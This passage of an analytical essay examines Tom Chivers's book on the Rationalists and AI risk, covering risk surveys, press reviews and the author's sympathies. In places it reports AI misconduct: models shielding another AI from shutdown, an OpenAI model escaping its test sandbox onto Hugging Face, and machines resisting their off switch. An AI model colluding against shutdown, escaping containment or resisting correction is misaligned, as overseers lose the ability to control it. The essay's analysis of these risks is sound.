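The missing claim is that one AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can successfully oppose it. The figures above show how a sudden rise could produce one. Suppose a rival goes through the same redesigns three months behind the leader, and each redesign takes half as long as the last. When the leader finishes its tenth redesign, it is 1,024 times as able as at the start. The rival has finished only two and is 4 times as able. If every redesign instead takes a year, the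 rival is never more than one redesign behind.

McCluskey calls the claim controversial but says it might be true even without a fast rise. This could happen, for example, if attack is easier than defence. A machine that released an engineered virus might not need to be much cleverer than the machines trying to make a vaccine. Defence would also depend on the other AIs trying to stop it. In the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment, models protected another AI from shutdown, which is a small reason to doubt that they would.

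McCluskey, by contrast, expects hundreds of promising attempts to build AGI, unlike the first Moon landing or the first atomic bomb. That makes it more likely that several capable systems will exist at once. If this is reassuring, it is a serious objection to the book's argument, and Chivers does not give the Rationalists' full answer to it.

### AI that helps to build AI

When Chivers wrote the book, machines that improved AI were mostly a prediction. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. That July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The signatories think it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress, but they see a real risk that AI will outpace people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support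 an international effort to develop ways of deliberately setting the pace of AI progress.

Google DeepMind's experience shows that AI can do much of the work without causing an explosion. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's index of AI capability rose at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

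An example shows how this is possible. Suppose that writing code is a third of the work of AI research and that AI makes it instantaneous. The other two-thirds, such as choosing what to try and waiting for experiments to finish, still takes as long as before, so research goes only one and a half times as fast. Machines would have to take over nearly all the work, including the parts people still do slowly, to produce the explosion Good described.

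The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later seemed to say something different. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true. If progress is becoming harder, AI's help might be keeping it steady, which would make it a major factor without any visible acceleration. He may also have been describing more recent work. So part of the loop that Good imagined now exists, with people still in it, but the October figures do not show it speeding up.

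### Extinction and road accidents

Chivers ends his Irish Times article by comparing the risk from AI with the risk of a road accident. He says AI researchers, on average, put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 15 to 20 per cent. Even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, that leaves "about a 1 or 2 per cent chance" in his children's lifetime. He puts his children's chance of dying in a road accident at about 0.5 per cent, and he worries about that a great deal.

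The division is right (it gives 1.5 to 2 per cent), and the reduced risk is still three or four times the risk from traffic. But each step assumes something:

- The researchers' average is a sensible place to start. Dividing by ten sounds cautious, but nothing in the survey suggests ten rather than two or a hundred. An average of 18 per cent would have to be 36 times too high for the two risks to be equal. Someone who thinks the whole argument rests on a mistake could easily believe that it is.
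- "Existential catastrophe" means "everyone dead", as Chivers puts it. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire did not define the term, which usually covers more than extinction.
- The catastrophe would come in his children's lifetime. The questionnaire asked about the long run and set no deadline. It also told people to assume that machines able to do most jobs would exist at some point.
- Half a per cent is the right figure for roads. Road accidents killed about 1,800 people a year in Britain when he wrote, which over an 80-year life is a risk of roughly 0.2 per cent. A lower figure helps his case.

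The two percentages also rest on different kinds of evidence. The AI figure summarises opinions about an event that has never happened, whereas the road figure comes from counting deaths, so somebody would notice if it were ten times too high.

However, the comparison leaves out the number of victims. A parent may fear two equally likely risks equally, even though a road accident kills a few people and extinction would kill everyone. The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes this point in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he says that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

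### Where the 18 per cent came from

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, whose average answers about catastrophe differed by a factor of four.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
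| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

Just over two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and these people were the most worried. They had chosen to spend several days discussing AGI, so they probably took it more seriously than most of their colleagues. Dividing by ten gives 0.8 per cent for the most-cited authors' average and 0.6 per cent for the Greek association's, so Chivers's comparison with road deaths still holds, but only narrowly.

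People who thought the subject foolish may also have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to show much. They advise taking the results with "some grains of salt" and say their aim was to gauge opinion, not to make well-founded predictions.

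The survey can also be used to test Crowley's remark, which leaves out everything between an extremely good outcome and a catastrophe. On average, people gave a 24 per cent chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely good" and an 18 per cent chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. Even this rather worried group gave the other 58 per cent to effects that were good on balance, neutral or bad on balance.

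The 18 per cent was the average probability that respondents gave, not the share who expected a catastrophe. All 170 could have answered 18 per cent without any of them believing that extinction would follow. Chivers reports the figure correctly in The Irish Times, but Mak's review for Reuters wrongly says that 18 per cent of respondents "believe that human extinction will follow". The Church Times makes the same mistake, saying that about one fifth of researchers believe it.

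### Newer surveys

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, with replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the wording and results of one question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the mean was 50.5 per cent.

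According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group tried to avoid this problem by writing to every author it could reach, keeping the topic vague in the invitation, and paying people to take part. These precautions make the survey better evidence than Müller and Bostrom's. They did not satisfy Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says he declined to take part after reading the questions, because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, including Dietterich, and roughly one in seven replied.

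A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. Karanam's summary is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and she answers that the survey "suggests not". This need not contradict the 2023 result, since a researcher who puts extinction at 5 per cent could still worry more about fraud or surveillance. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of the researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can support that policy without expecting extinction.

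The most useful recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because they separate the danger from the question of how fast AI improves. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Many forecasters thought faster progress more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, which is close to Chivers's reason for worrying about a sudden jump. Some thought smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before so many people died.

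### What the averages hide

The median risk in the 2023 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent. A few high answers can pull a mean up a long way. If nine people say 2 per cent and one says 90, the mean is about 11 per cent, which none of them said. The median is 2 per cent, the typical answer, but using it ignores the possibility that the worried person is right. Someone who thought each of the ten equally likely to be right would use the mean.

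The choice between mean and median matters for Chivers's calculation. Müller and Bostrom reported medians for their dates but means for the chance of catastrophe. A tenth of the 2023 mean is 1.6 per cent, about three times his figure for road deaths, while a tenth of the median is 0.5 per cent, the same as his figure.

Averages also make people seem to agree on what they are estimating. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Researchers' estimates from autumn 2026 also had different time limits and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, including ones from Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security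 Institute, gave his own in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

| Who | Outcome | Time limit or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% (median) |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
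| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Averaging these five numbers would not give a meaningful probability, because they are estimates for different events. Even the two 10 per cent figures differ in this way, since Hubinger's is the chance that everyone dies within a decade and the panel's is the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies this century.

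Agreement can also mislead. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The answers probably echo the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts, so all 241 may carry little more information than the surveys did. People copy one another too, though less directly. A researcher who has read that her colleagues say 10 per cent may give a similar answer without working it out herself.

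Some people who give numbers say much the same about their own. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", but a month earlier he had told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Irving says he does not claim his 50 per cent is precise. He uses it to convey that the most basic disputes about AI safety remain open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course.

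## What the newspapers and magazines said

Robyn Mak of Reuters Breakingviews and Steven Poole of The Spectator reviewed *The AI Does Not Hate You* when it came out. They liked Chivers's reporting but found the book untidy. Both thought the danger from AI was worth taking seriously, though neither said how large they believed it was.

### The reviews of 2019

Mak called the book "fascinating" and "meticulously researched", and spent most of her review on the argument about AI. She complained mainly that the book "meanders into bizarre discussions", including a whole chapter on whether the Rationalists are a sex cult, and that it is "frustratingly light" on what anyone is doing to reduce the danger. She added, in fairness to Chivers, that probably not much was being done.

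The detours are a fault only for readers who want a book about AI. Weidenfeld & Nicolson sold it as a book about a community, and the part called "Dark Sides" takes up 11 per cent of it. The complaint about remedies is more serious, because readers persuaded by the argument will want to know what to do. Mak wanted regulation, which she thought AI's effects on war, surveillance and society justified even if policymakers found the apocalypse far-fetched. She noticed that the book's account of safety work hardly mentions governments or companies such as Google. Her list of the organisations it does mention included "Elon Musk's OpenAI", although Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018.

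Poole, writing in October 2019, found the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". He wondered whether the Rationalists were one more movement expecting the end of the world, or a "sex cult", as one sceptic had called them. Even if they were, he wrote, people might need to take them seriously, just as they should the possibility of a big asteroid hitting the Earth, which might be unlikely but could cause extinction.

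Poole concedes less than he seems to when he compares AI with an asteroid, because someone could accept everything he says about asteroids and still think Chivers wildly wrong about AI. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive roughly once in a hundred million years, which is a chance of about one in a million per century. Chivers's cautious figure for AI is 1 or 2 per cent in his children's lifetime, at least ten thousand times higher.

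Poole treated the danger as remote in his opening paragraph. He wrote that the "absolute current state of the art" was being better than people at chess, or about as good as them at analysing some medical scans. He pointed out that companies had secretly hired thousands of people to check recordings from phone assistants, so much of what they sold as AI still depended on human labour.

This summary was ungenerous even in 2019. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016, and that February OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. But few readers of The Spectator would have used anything that looked like the beginning of a superintelligence. Poole ended by hoping that the excitement over AI would at least produce a home version of a Berkeley robot that had been folding towels since 2011.

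The Church Times discussed the book in a leading article in July 2019. The writer called several of the book's observations "chilling" but was more interested in machines that people already owned, such as satnavs, which might make drivers less capable. The writer also worried, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, about what would happen to "imperfect, adolescent thought" when a pupil could instantly download a finished, computer-generated essay.

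The leader writer took Mickey's brooms as a warning about what can happen if programmers overlook "even one eventuality", and thought the problem was the lack of "a coherent ethical framework". The first point is a good reading of the story, but the second doesn't follow from it. Mickey knew that flooding the room was bad. He failed to put that knowledge into the broom's instructions, and a better ethical framework would not have helped him do it.

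All three writers retold the problem of goals, but they differed in which other steps of the argument they included.

| Writer | When AGI might come | How it could quickly surpass people | Why its goals may not be ours | Why it would resist being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poole | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Church Times | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The problem of goals probably appears in all three because the examples of brooms and paperclips are easy to retell in a few lines. None of the writers argued against any of the steps. Poole came closest when he quoted the researcher who found the premise silly, but he then answered the objection. Mak and the Church Times both relied for timing on the survey behind Chivers's date of 2075, and both misread its figure for catastrophe. A specialist might have caught that mistake, or asked why a sudden jump was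 likely. Readers who knew the subject, such as Aaronson and McCluskey, wrote about the book on their own blogs.

### Extracts and year-end lists

The publisher's page for the book quotes three more papers. The Times called it "an intellectual history of our times" and The Big Issue called it "excellent". The Times Literary Supplement's reviewer found it "informative" and compared its method to that of the writers who chronicled Silicon Valley for Wired magazine in the 1990s. The reviewer was also moved by Chivers's fears about the future, and singled out "a resonant moment" when he tells the head of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Rationalist training organisation, "I'm scared for my children".

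Publishers choose such quotes to sell books, so the quotes are poor evidence of what the full reviews concluded. These praise the book's scope and its author's candour, and a reviewer could have written any of them while thinking the argument about AI completely mistaken.

The Times named the book one of its science books of 2019, according to an author's note on Schweitzer Online. Janklow & Nesbit's *Tom Chivers in Sunday Times Best Books of the Year* quotes the Sunday Times notice, which describes Chivers as trying to "navigate the utopias and dystopias" of a future with AI and explains the title with the line "The AI does not hate you; you are irrelevant to it." That explanation is closer to Soares's "side effect" version of the argument than to Yudkowsky's sentence, in which the machine has a use for people's atoms.

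### The comparison with Stuart Russell

Poole reviewed Chivers's book together with *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose textbook Chivers cites in support of the Rationalists. Poole introduced Russell as "not among the cultists" and preferred Russell's book, which he found "more nutritiously reasoned and orderly" and funnier than the usual Silicon Valley writing.

Yet the two books make much the same case. Poole explained the paperclip machine, and why it would disable its own off switch, when discussing Russell, but Chivers also describes a paperclip machine, as well as a chess machine that won't let anyone unplug it. So Poole preferred Russell's presentation and knowledge, which does not count against Chivers's conclusion.

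Other reviewers also took the danger seriously when Russell was the author. Naughton, in *Computer Says Go*, his review of *Human Compatible* for the Literary Review, called the prospect of building superintelligent machines the biggest question about AI. Vernon, in *AI and forgetting being human*, a review for the Church Times, praised Russell as "a recognised expert" who avoids unnecessary hype. Vernon accepted that machines more intelligent than people should worry us, even though they were unlikely to arrive this century. Poole reported Russell's own guess that they would arrive in about 80 years.

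Russell also proposed a remedy, which Mak had found missing from Chivers's book. As Poole summarises it, designers should avoid giving a machine fixed goals. The machine should be unsure what people want, and work out what to do by observing their preferences.

This could make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose, for example, that it estimates a plan has a 60 per cent chance of pleasing its owner, worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance of harming her, worth −10. If it goes ahead, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first shows her the plan and lets her switch it off when the plan is harmful, it gets 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, an average of 6, so it leaves the switch alone.

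The protection depends on the machine's doubt and the owner's judgement. A machine certain that its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting, and one whose owner chose wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time would do better by ignoring her. Poole raised another difficulty, that some people have evil preferences, but said the proposal "sounds like a start". It gave him something to assess as engineering, which he had not found in Chivers's book.

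### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Chivers called the danger small but not negligible. Six years later, British reviewers met a much more extreme form of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title the two meant literally. Their certainty surely explains some of the reviews' harsher tone.

In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), The Guardian's reviewer responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that people have often played down catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. The reviewer wrote that history is also full of predicted catastrophes that never came, such as Malthus's population crisis and the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky himself once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

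That failed forecast is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates, but it has less bearing on whether a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous. The Y2K bug is also an awkward example, since it caused little disruption partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. The Guardian's reviewer acknowledged that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Poole had similarly allowed that people who might belong to a cult could be right.

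The Spectator's coverage was less patient in 2025 than in 2019. In *The end is nigh*, James Ball (2025) described the book as a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" and terrible geopolitics. He did not doubt Yudkowsky's importance, noting that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder and that Sam Altman credits him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He also did not repeat Poole's complaint that AI could do very little, and agreed that it had advanced faster than expected and that nobody fully understands how current models reason.

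Ball objected that the book jumps from today's models to a machine that could easily kill everyone, without explaining how anyone would get to such a machine, why safeguards would inevitably fail or why people would necessarily die. Collier made much the same complaint about the missing path from today's models to such a machine. Ball's last point is too strong, because the book has a chapter on why a machine would not spare people, whether or not one finds it convincing.

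Mak had found too few remedies in Chivers, whereas Ball was alarmed by one in Yudkowsky and Soares, a proposal that nuclear powers track AI research and attack any country that pursues it. He doubted that China would accept an American strike on North Korea over AI research, and thought the plan had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to the policy, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

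The Spectator's writers have since disagreed about the danger of AI. *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), a comment piece in The Spectator Australia, pointed to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* described "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, as "pseudo-scientific".

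### Philip Ball and the experts

In September 2026 the argument reached people who would not have read a book about it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X. Hubinger then supported him, citing his own estimate of over 10 per cent. Victoria Derbyshire, presenting the BBC's *Newsnight*, replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told her that this estimate was not unreasonable.

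The science writer Philip Ball (a different Ball from the Spectator's) described that exchange with dismay in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published by Prospect in October. He wrote that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology knew best. He argued that the real answer to the claims "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate.

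In 2019, Chivers cited experts to persuade readers that "a strange bunch" deserved a hearing. Seven years later, Ball thinks people give experts' credentials too much weight. He is right that building AI doesn't make someone an authority on extinction. Engineers know more than most people about what they can build next, but rather less about how governments would respond.

Ball's charge that the industry imposed the story is harder to accept. He traces the warnings to Bostrom's 2014 book, and Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms is older still. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was selling an AI system. Some people who later founded AI companies did listen to them, so the idea and the industry developed together. But a company can profit from an idea that it did not invent, and the idea may still be true.

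Ball had made more specific objections three weeks earlier in The New World. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but wrote that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". He also cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen for present dangers. Ball's examples of these dangers include fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. He was just as critical of the optimists, and said that Demis Hassabis's forecast of an end to all disease within about a decade leaves drug developers staring into the distance.

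Ball fears that talk of extinction will distract from nearer harms. Mak had also worried about those harms in 2019, but she did not suggest that such talk would draw attention away from them. Whether it does depends on how governments respond, since a rule that made companies secure their systems would help with both fraud and runaway machines.

Both concerns apply to an incident that Coxon cited when CNN asked him how AI could cause extinction. OpenAI had meant to test a model in a sealed environment, but the model got out and into the data platform Hugging Face. Many reports said that it had "gone rogue". Ball preferred Melanie Mitchell's explanation, that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball added that people could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention".

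Mitchell explains how the model could get out, but not why it took that route, and a rule that people must always pay attention is a weak safeguard. But Chivers's own example from *Fantasia* supports Ball's larger point that talk of rogue machines lets companies escape blame, since viewers don't blame the broom for the flood.

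## The author's sympathy as a reason to trust him and a reason to doubt him

In his New World article, Philip Ball argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Chivers has never worked in the industry, but a similar objection applies to him because he grew fond of the Rationalists and decided they might be right.

Chivers told readers of The Irish Times that his book was about the Rationalists, their fears "and whether I think they're right". His verdict is cautious. He thinks the risk that humanity won't survive AI is small, at 1 or 2 per cent, but too large to ignore. Yet he also came away from visiting the Rationalists thinking that the world may one day owe them its survival, a conclusion few journalists reach about people who expect an apocalypse.

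### On the edge of the community

According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky agreed only to answer technical questions, by Skype. In an interview published in early 2021, Chivers said Yudkowsky had been wary of him. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the popular Rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, had been stand-offish. Chivers didn't blame them, since he thought it wise to start out suspicious of journalists. Paul Crowley was friendlier and took Chivers under his wing.

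Yudkowsky therefore had little chance to charm Chivers, but Chivers also had little chance to question him in person about his failed forecasts or his position in the community. He had to rely more on published writing and on members who were glad to help. His review of *Superintelligence* had also put him on good terms with some of his subjects before he had a book to write.

In the same interview, he said he especially admired Crowley and Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). If he disagrees with either of them, he said, his first reaction is "well, then I'm probably wrong". That can be sensible, since a friend who was right in nine of your last ten disagreements will probably be right in the next one. But a reporter needs to test his best sources hardest on the subject they care about most, and both of them took seriously the danger he was investigating.

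### Fear for his children

Near the end of the book, Chivers tries an exercise that CFAR teaches, called internal double crux. A crux is a belief that would change your mind about a larger question if you gave it up. Suppose two parents disagree about letting their daughter cycle to school. If both parents' views depend on how dangerous the main junction is, that is their double crux, and they can go and look at the junction instead of arguing about independence. In the internal version, one person does this with two of their own conflicting attitudes.

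Chivers applies a CFAR exercise to his conflicting attitudes to AI. During it he faces his fear for his children, in a passage that moved the Times Literary Supplement's reviewer. He admits that the exercise "sounds a bit mystical and self-helpy" but insists that it isn't. McCluskey calls the description really great but says it covers maybe 3 per cent of what CFAR teaches, and compares it to a blind man's clear account of the upper half of an elephant's trunk.

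McCluskey also thinks Chivers missed the point of including the CFAR exercise. The book's seven chapters on biases end with what Chivers calls the most important one, that knowing about biases can make you more biased. This leaves the reader wondering what would help. Many Rationalists see CFAR's exercises as a continuation of their work on bias, but Chivers presents this one separately, as a way of dealing with his feelings.

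Chivers may have learned from the exercise that he took the argument more seriously than he had admitted, but he could not learn whether it was right, because a persuasive mistake would have frightened him just as much. He also used a technique from the people he was supposed to be judging. But he told his readers about the exercise and his fear instead of writing as though he were detached, so they can allow for both.

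### Praise from insiders

Aaronson says the book is almost the only outsider's study of the Rationalists that judges their ideas "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He thinks Chivers's training in philosophy was crucial. Chivers wants to understand a complicated argument and be able to repeat it accurately before he attacks it, and he often puts objections to the Rationalists that would refute their worldview if correct.

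McCluskey, who has been mostly an insider since 2012, normally avoids books by science writers because he thinks they prefer good stories to deep understanding. He didn't find Chivers's understanding quite deep, but he was surprised by how much Chivers had read and how careful he was to write only about what he understood. McCluskey often found passages "close, but not quite right", though he rarely blamed Chivers for this.

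Many people on LessWrong had been suspicious of the project, and one reader there was relieved that Chivers had avoided easy jokes about nerds. Another recommended the book to his parents. He also noticed that Chivers repeatedly writes "UCLA Berkeley", confusing two campuses of the University of California, and leaves out the relaunch of LessWrong, which began in 2017.

Such praise is evidence that Chivers described the community accurately, but the evidence is weaker if its members would also praise inaccurate books that treat them kindly. Suppose a reader initially thinks the book has a 50 per cent chance of being accurate. If insiders would praise 90 per cent of accurate books about themselves and 30 per cent of inaccurate but kind ones, their praise raises that chance to 75 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). Their praise is not evidence that AI is dangerous, because they would welcome a faithful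 account of their argument about AI whether or not the argument was right.

In his review, Aaronson calls the book a triumph but says he still doesn't know whether misaligned AI is worth worrying about in his lifetime, his children's or even the next 500 years.

Wood (2019), a futurist who shares the worry about AI, calls the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical" in his review, *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*. About half of it was already familiar to him, and it didn't change his mind about anything. He recommends it to people who are unsure what to think, and adds that if it leaves them more worried about superintelligence, "that's no bad thing". The recommendation is honest, but he might not have given it to a book that left readers less worried.

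The insiders' complaints are stronger evidence than their praise, because loyalty doesn't explain the complaints. McCluskey objects to Chivers's statement that the Rationalists are "thoroughgoing utilitarians", people who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He says most leading Rationalists judge acts by their consequences but avoid committing to such a specific theory, and worry about whether they are trying to maximise the right thing.

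McCluskey is also more critical than Chivers of one remedy in the book. Chivers reports that Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, wants treaties under which companies would submit any AGI design to outside scrutiny before switching it on. The book mentions one weakness, that firms might lie. McCluskey points out that a developer might try a new version every day, perhaps with one number slightly changed. Checking each version would cause long delays and give companies a strong reason to evade the rule. A workable treaty would have to pick out the few design choices that matter, and he saw little sign that experts were close to agreeing on them.

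McCluskey would have liked Chivers and Yudkowsky to write a book together, and he calls this one "a close substitute". That is high praise for how Chivers explains Yudkowsky's ideas, but it is less reassuring given that Chivers also has to judge whether Yudkowsky is right.

### The charge that he is a "closet rationalist"

Aaronson predicted that critics would call Chivers "a closet rationalist" who understood the Rationalists so well, and agreed with them so often, that he could not claim detachment. Aaronson replied that the book is what you get when you treat them as very clever, unusual people you might learn something from, "rather than as monkeys in a zoo". That is a good defence of taking the ideas seriously, but it does not settle whether a writer who likes his subjects will notice when they are wrong.

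Aaronson's history shows how liking people can get mixed up with agreeing with them. He gives four reasons for moving closer to the Rationalists: they had supported him when other people attacked him online, he admired Alexander's writing, AI had made astounding progress, and researchers on AI risk had begun to publish papers that interested him. He says he could learn from the attack only who his friends were, not whether anyone would build a dangerous AI. A commenter replied that good company and good blog posts are reasons to join a social club, and that an intellectual movement ought to offer something more substantial.

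Chivers thanked Aaronson in the comments and said he was honoured by the review. On the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021, Chivers called himself "rationalist-adjacent" and said he loved the community but was not really part of it. He imagined it as a set of circles, where the outermost holds people who once enjoyed a single post of Alexander's and the innermost is a room where Yudkowsky, Alexander and two others are playing a game called Dungeons & Discourse. He placed himself somewhere between the two.

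Chivers also says that his forecasts "absolutely stink" and that, on the fringes of the community, he gets good social feedback for admitting it. The Rationalists are rewarding an excellent habit, but a writer who enjoys a group's approval has something to lose by disappointing it, even if nobody pays him.

Chivers told the forum that the novelist Terry Pratchett once called him "far too nice to be a journalist". But he isn't nice to everyone he writes about. He said that when he wrote about charities promoting quack autism treatments, it was "100% my intention" to damage them, because he believed they were hurting children. His kindness to the Rationalists therefore reflects his judgement of them, not just his temperament.

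A more serious version of the charge is that Chivers judges the Rationalists' claims by their own methods. He weighs the claims with probabilities and expected values, and settles his own doubts with one of their exercises. If these methods exaggerate remote dangers, he will too, and he can't use them to detect the error. His one outside check was his interviews with AI researchers, including the one who found the whole premise silly.

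### The cult chapter

In one chapter, Chivers considers whether the Rationalists are a cult and decides that they are not. A LessWrong reader found his discussion sensible, but that is weak evidence for his conclusion, because members of a cult would presumably also have welcomed it.

It is fair to ask whether the Rationalists are a cult, since they have an admired founder, a prophecy of extinction or immortality, and unusual sexual customs. But Aaronson, whom the community's "cultier aspects" had once repelled, reports that Rationalists relish a challenge to their beliefs. He calls Alexander, with his constant doubts, "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history". McCluskey says the Californian circles he moved in took up polyamory, having several partners with everyone's knowledge, shortly before the Rationalists became a distinct culture. If so, they adopted a local custom rather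 than one their founder invented.

A group's willingness to argue is good evidence that it doesn't suppress doubt, as cults do. It is weaker evidence about how the group treats members who are vulnerable or want to leave. People who left unhappily would know more about that than the contented members who are most likely to welcome a visiting journalist.

Later events make the chapter look less complete. James Ball wrote in The Spectator in 2025 that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm behind Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency collapse, and an activist called Ziz. Ball describes Ziz's followers as an "extremist rationalist cult" and mentions accusations that the group led to several murders and suicides in the United States.

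Chivers could not have reported the financial collapse or the killings, which came after his book. Ball's link between them is also weak, because many people read the same fan fiction and harmed nobody. But a loose community that isn't a cult can still contain one. A group that admires people for following strange arguments to their conclusions may be risky for a few of its members, and Chivers could have missed that risk even if he was right about the Rationalists in general.

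Chivers's sympathy for Yudkowsky's followers has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He argues in one chapter that you cannot find the truth by psychoanalysing the people who disagree about it, which is a good rule. The followers might believe in a coming superintelligence because they miss religion, and they could still be right. Likewise, Chivers's affection for them doesn't make their argument wrong.

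### Feminism and the neoreactionaries

The chapters on feminism and the neoreactionaries give better reason to doubt Chivers. They are six and five pages long, and a LessWrong reader who liked them said they offer much the same defence that Alexander would. That is a problem even if the defence is correct, because Alexander is one of the people Chivers is writing about.

Chivers argues that a community willing to discuss anything politely will attract people whom nobody else will talk to, such as the neoreactionaries. This plausibly explains why they turned up, but it doesn't show what effect they had. If two people in a room of a hundred hold extreme views, the important question is how many of the other 98 come to share them.

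The feminism chapter covers a row that began on Aaronson's blog in 2014. In a discussion of sexual harassment, Aaronson wrote that as a young man he had been terrified that women would think he was a creep, and that some of this fear came from harassment-prevention workshops and feminist books. He said he did not recognise himself in descriptions of "male privilege" and was only 97 per cent on board with feminism. Some feminist bloggers attacked him, and Alexander wrote 10,000 words in his defence.

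In the passage Aaronson reprints, Chivers explains the comment at length and calls it "thoughtful and rather sweet". He represents its critics with two scornful quotations, one of which calls it "a yalp of entitlement". He then gives Alexander's reply that privilege is not a single scale, so society can make both women in science and shy men miserable, in different ways.

A better opponent than the ones Chivers quotes could accept all of that. She might say that Aaronson's suffering was real, but that a conversation about the harassment of women had turned into one about him, as such conversations often do. In this passage, Chivers presents one side at its best and the other at its worst, which he avoids doing when he explains arguments about AI. The passage also affects how much weight to give Aaronson's review, since he was praising a book that had taken his side in a painful quarrel.

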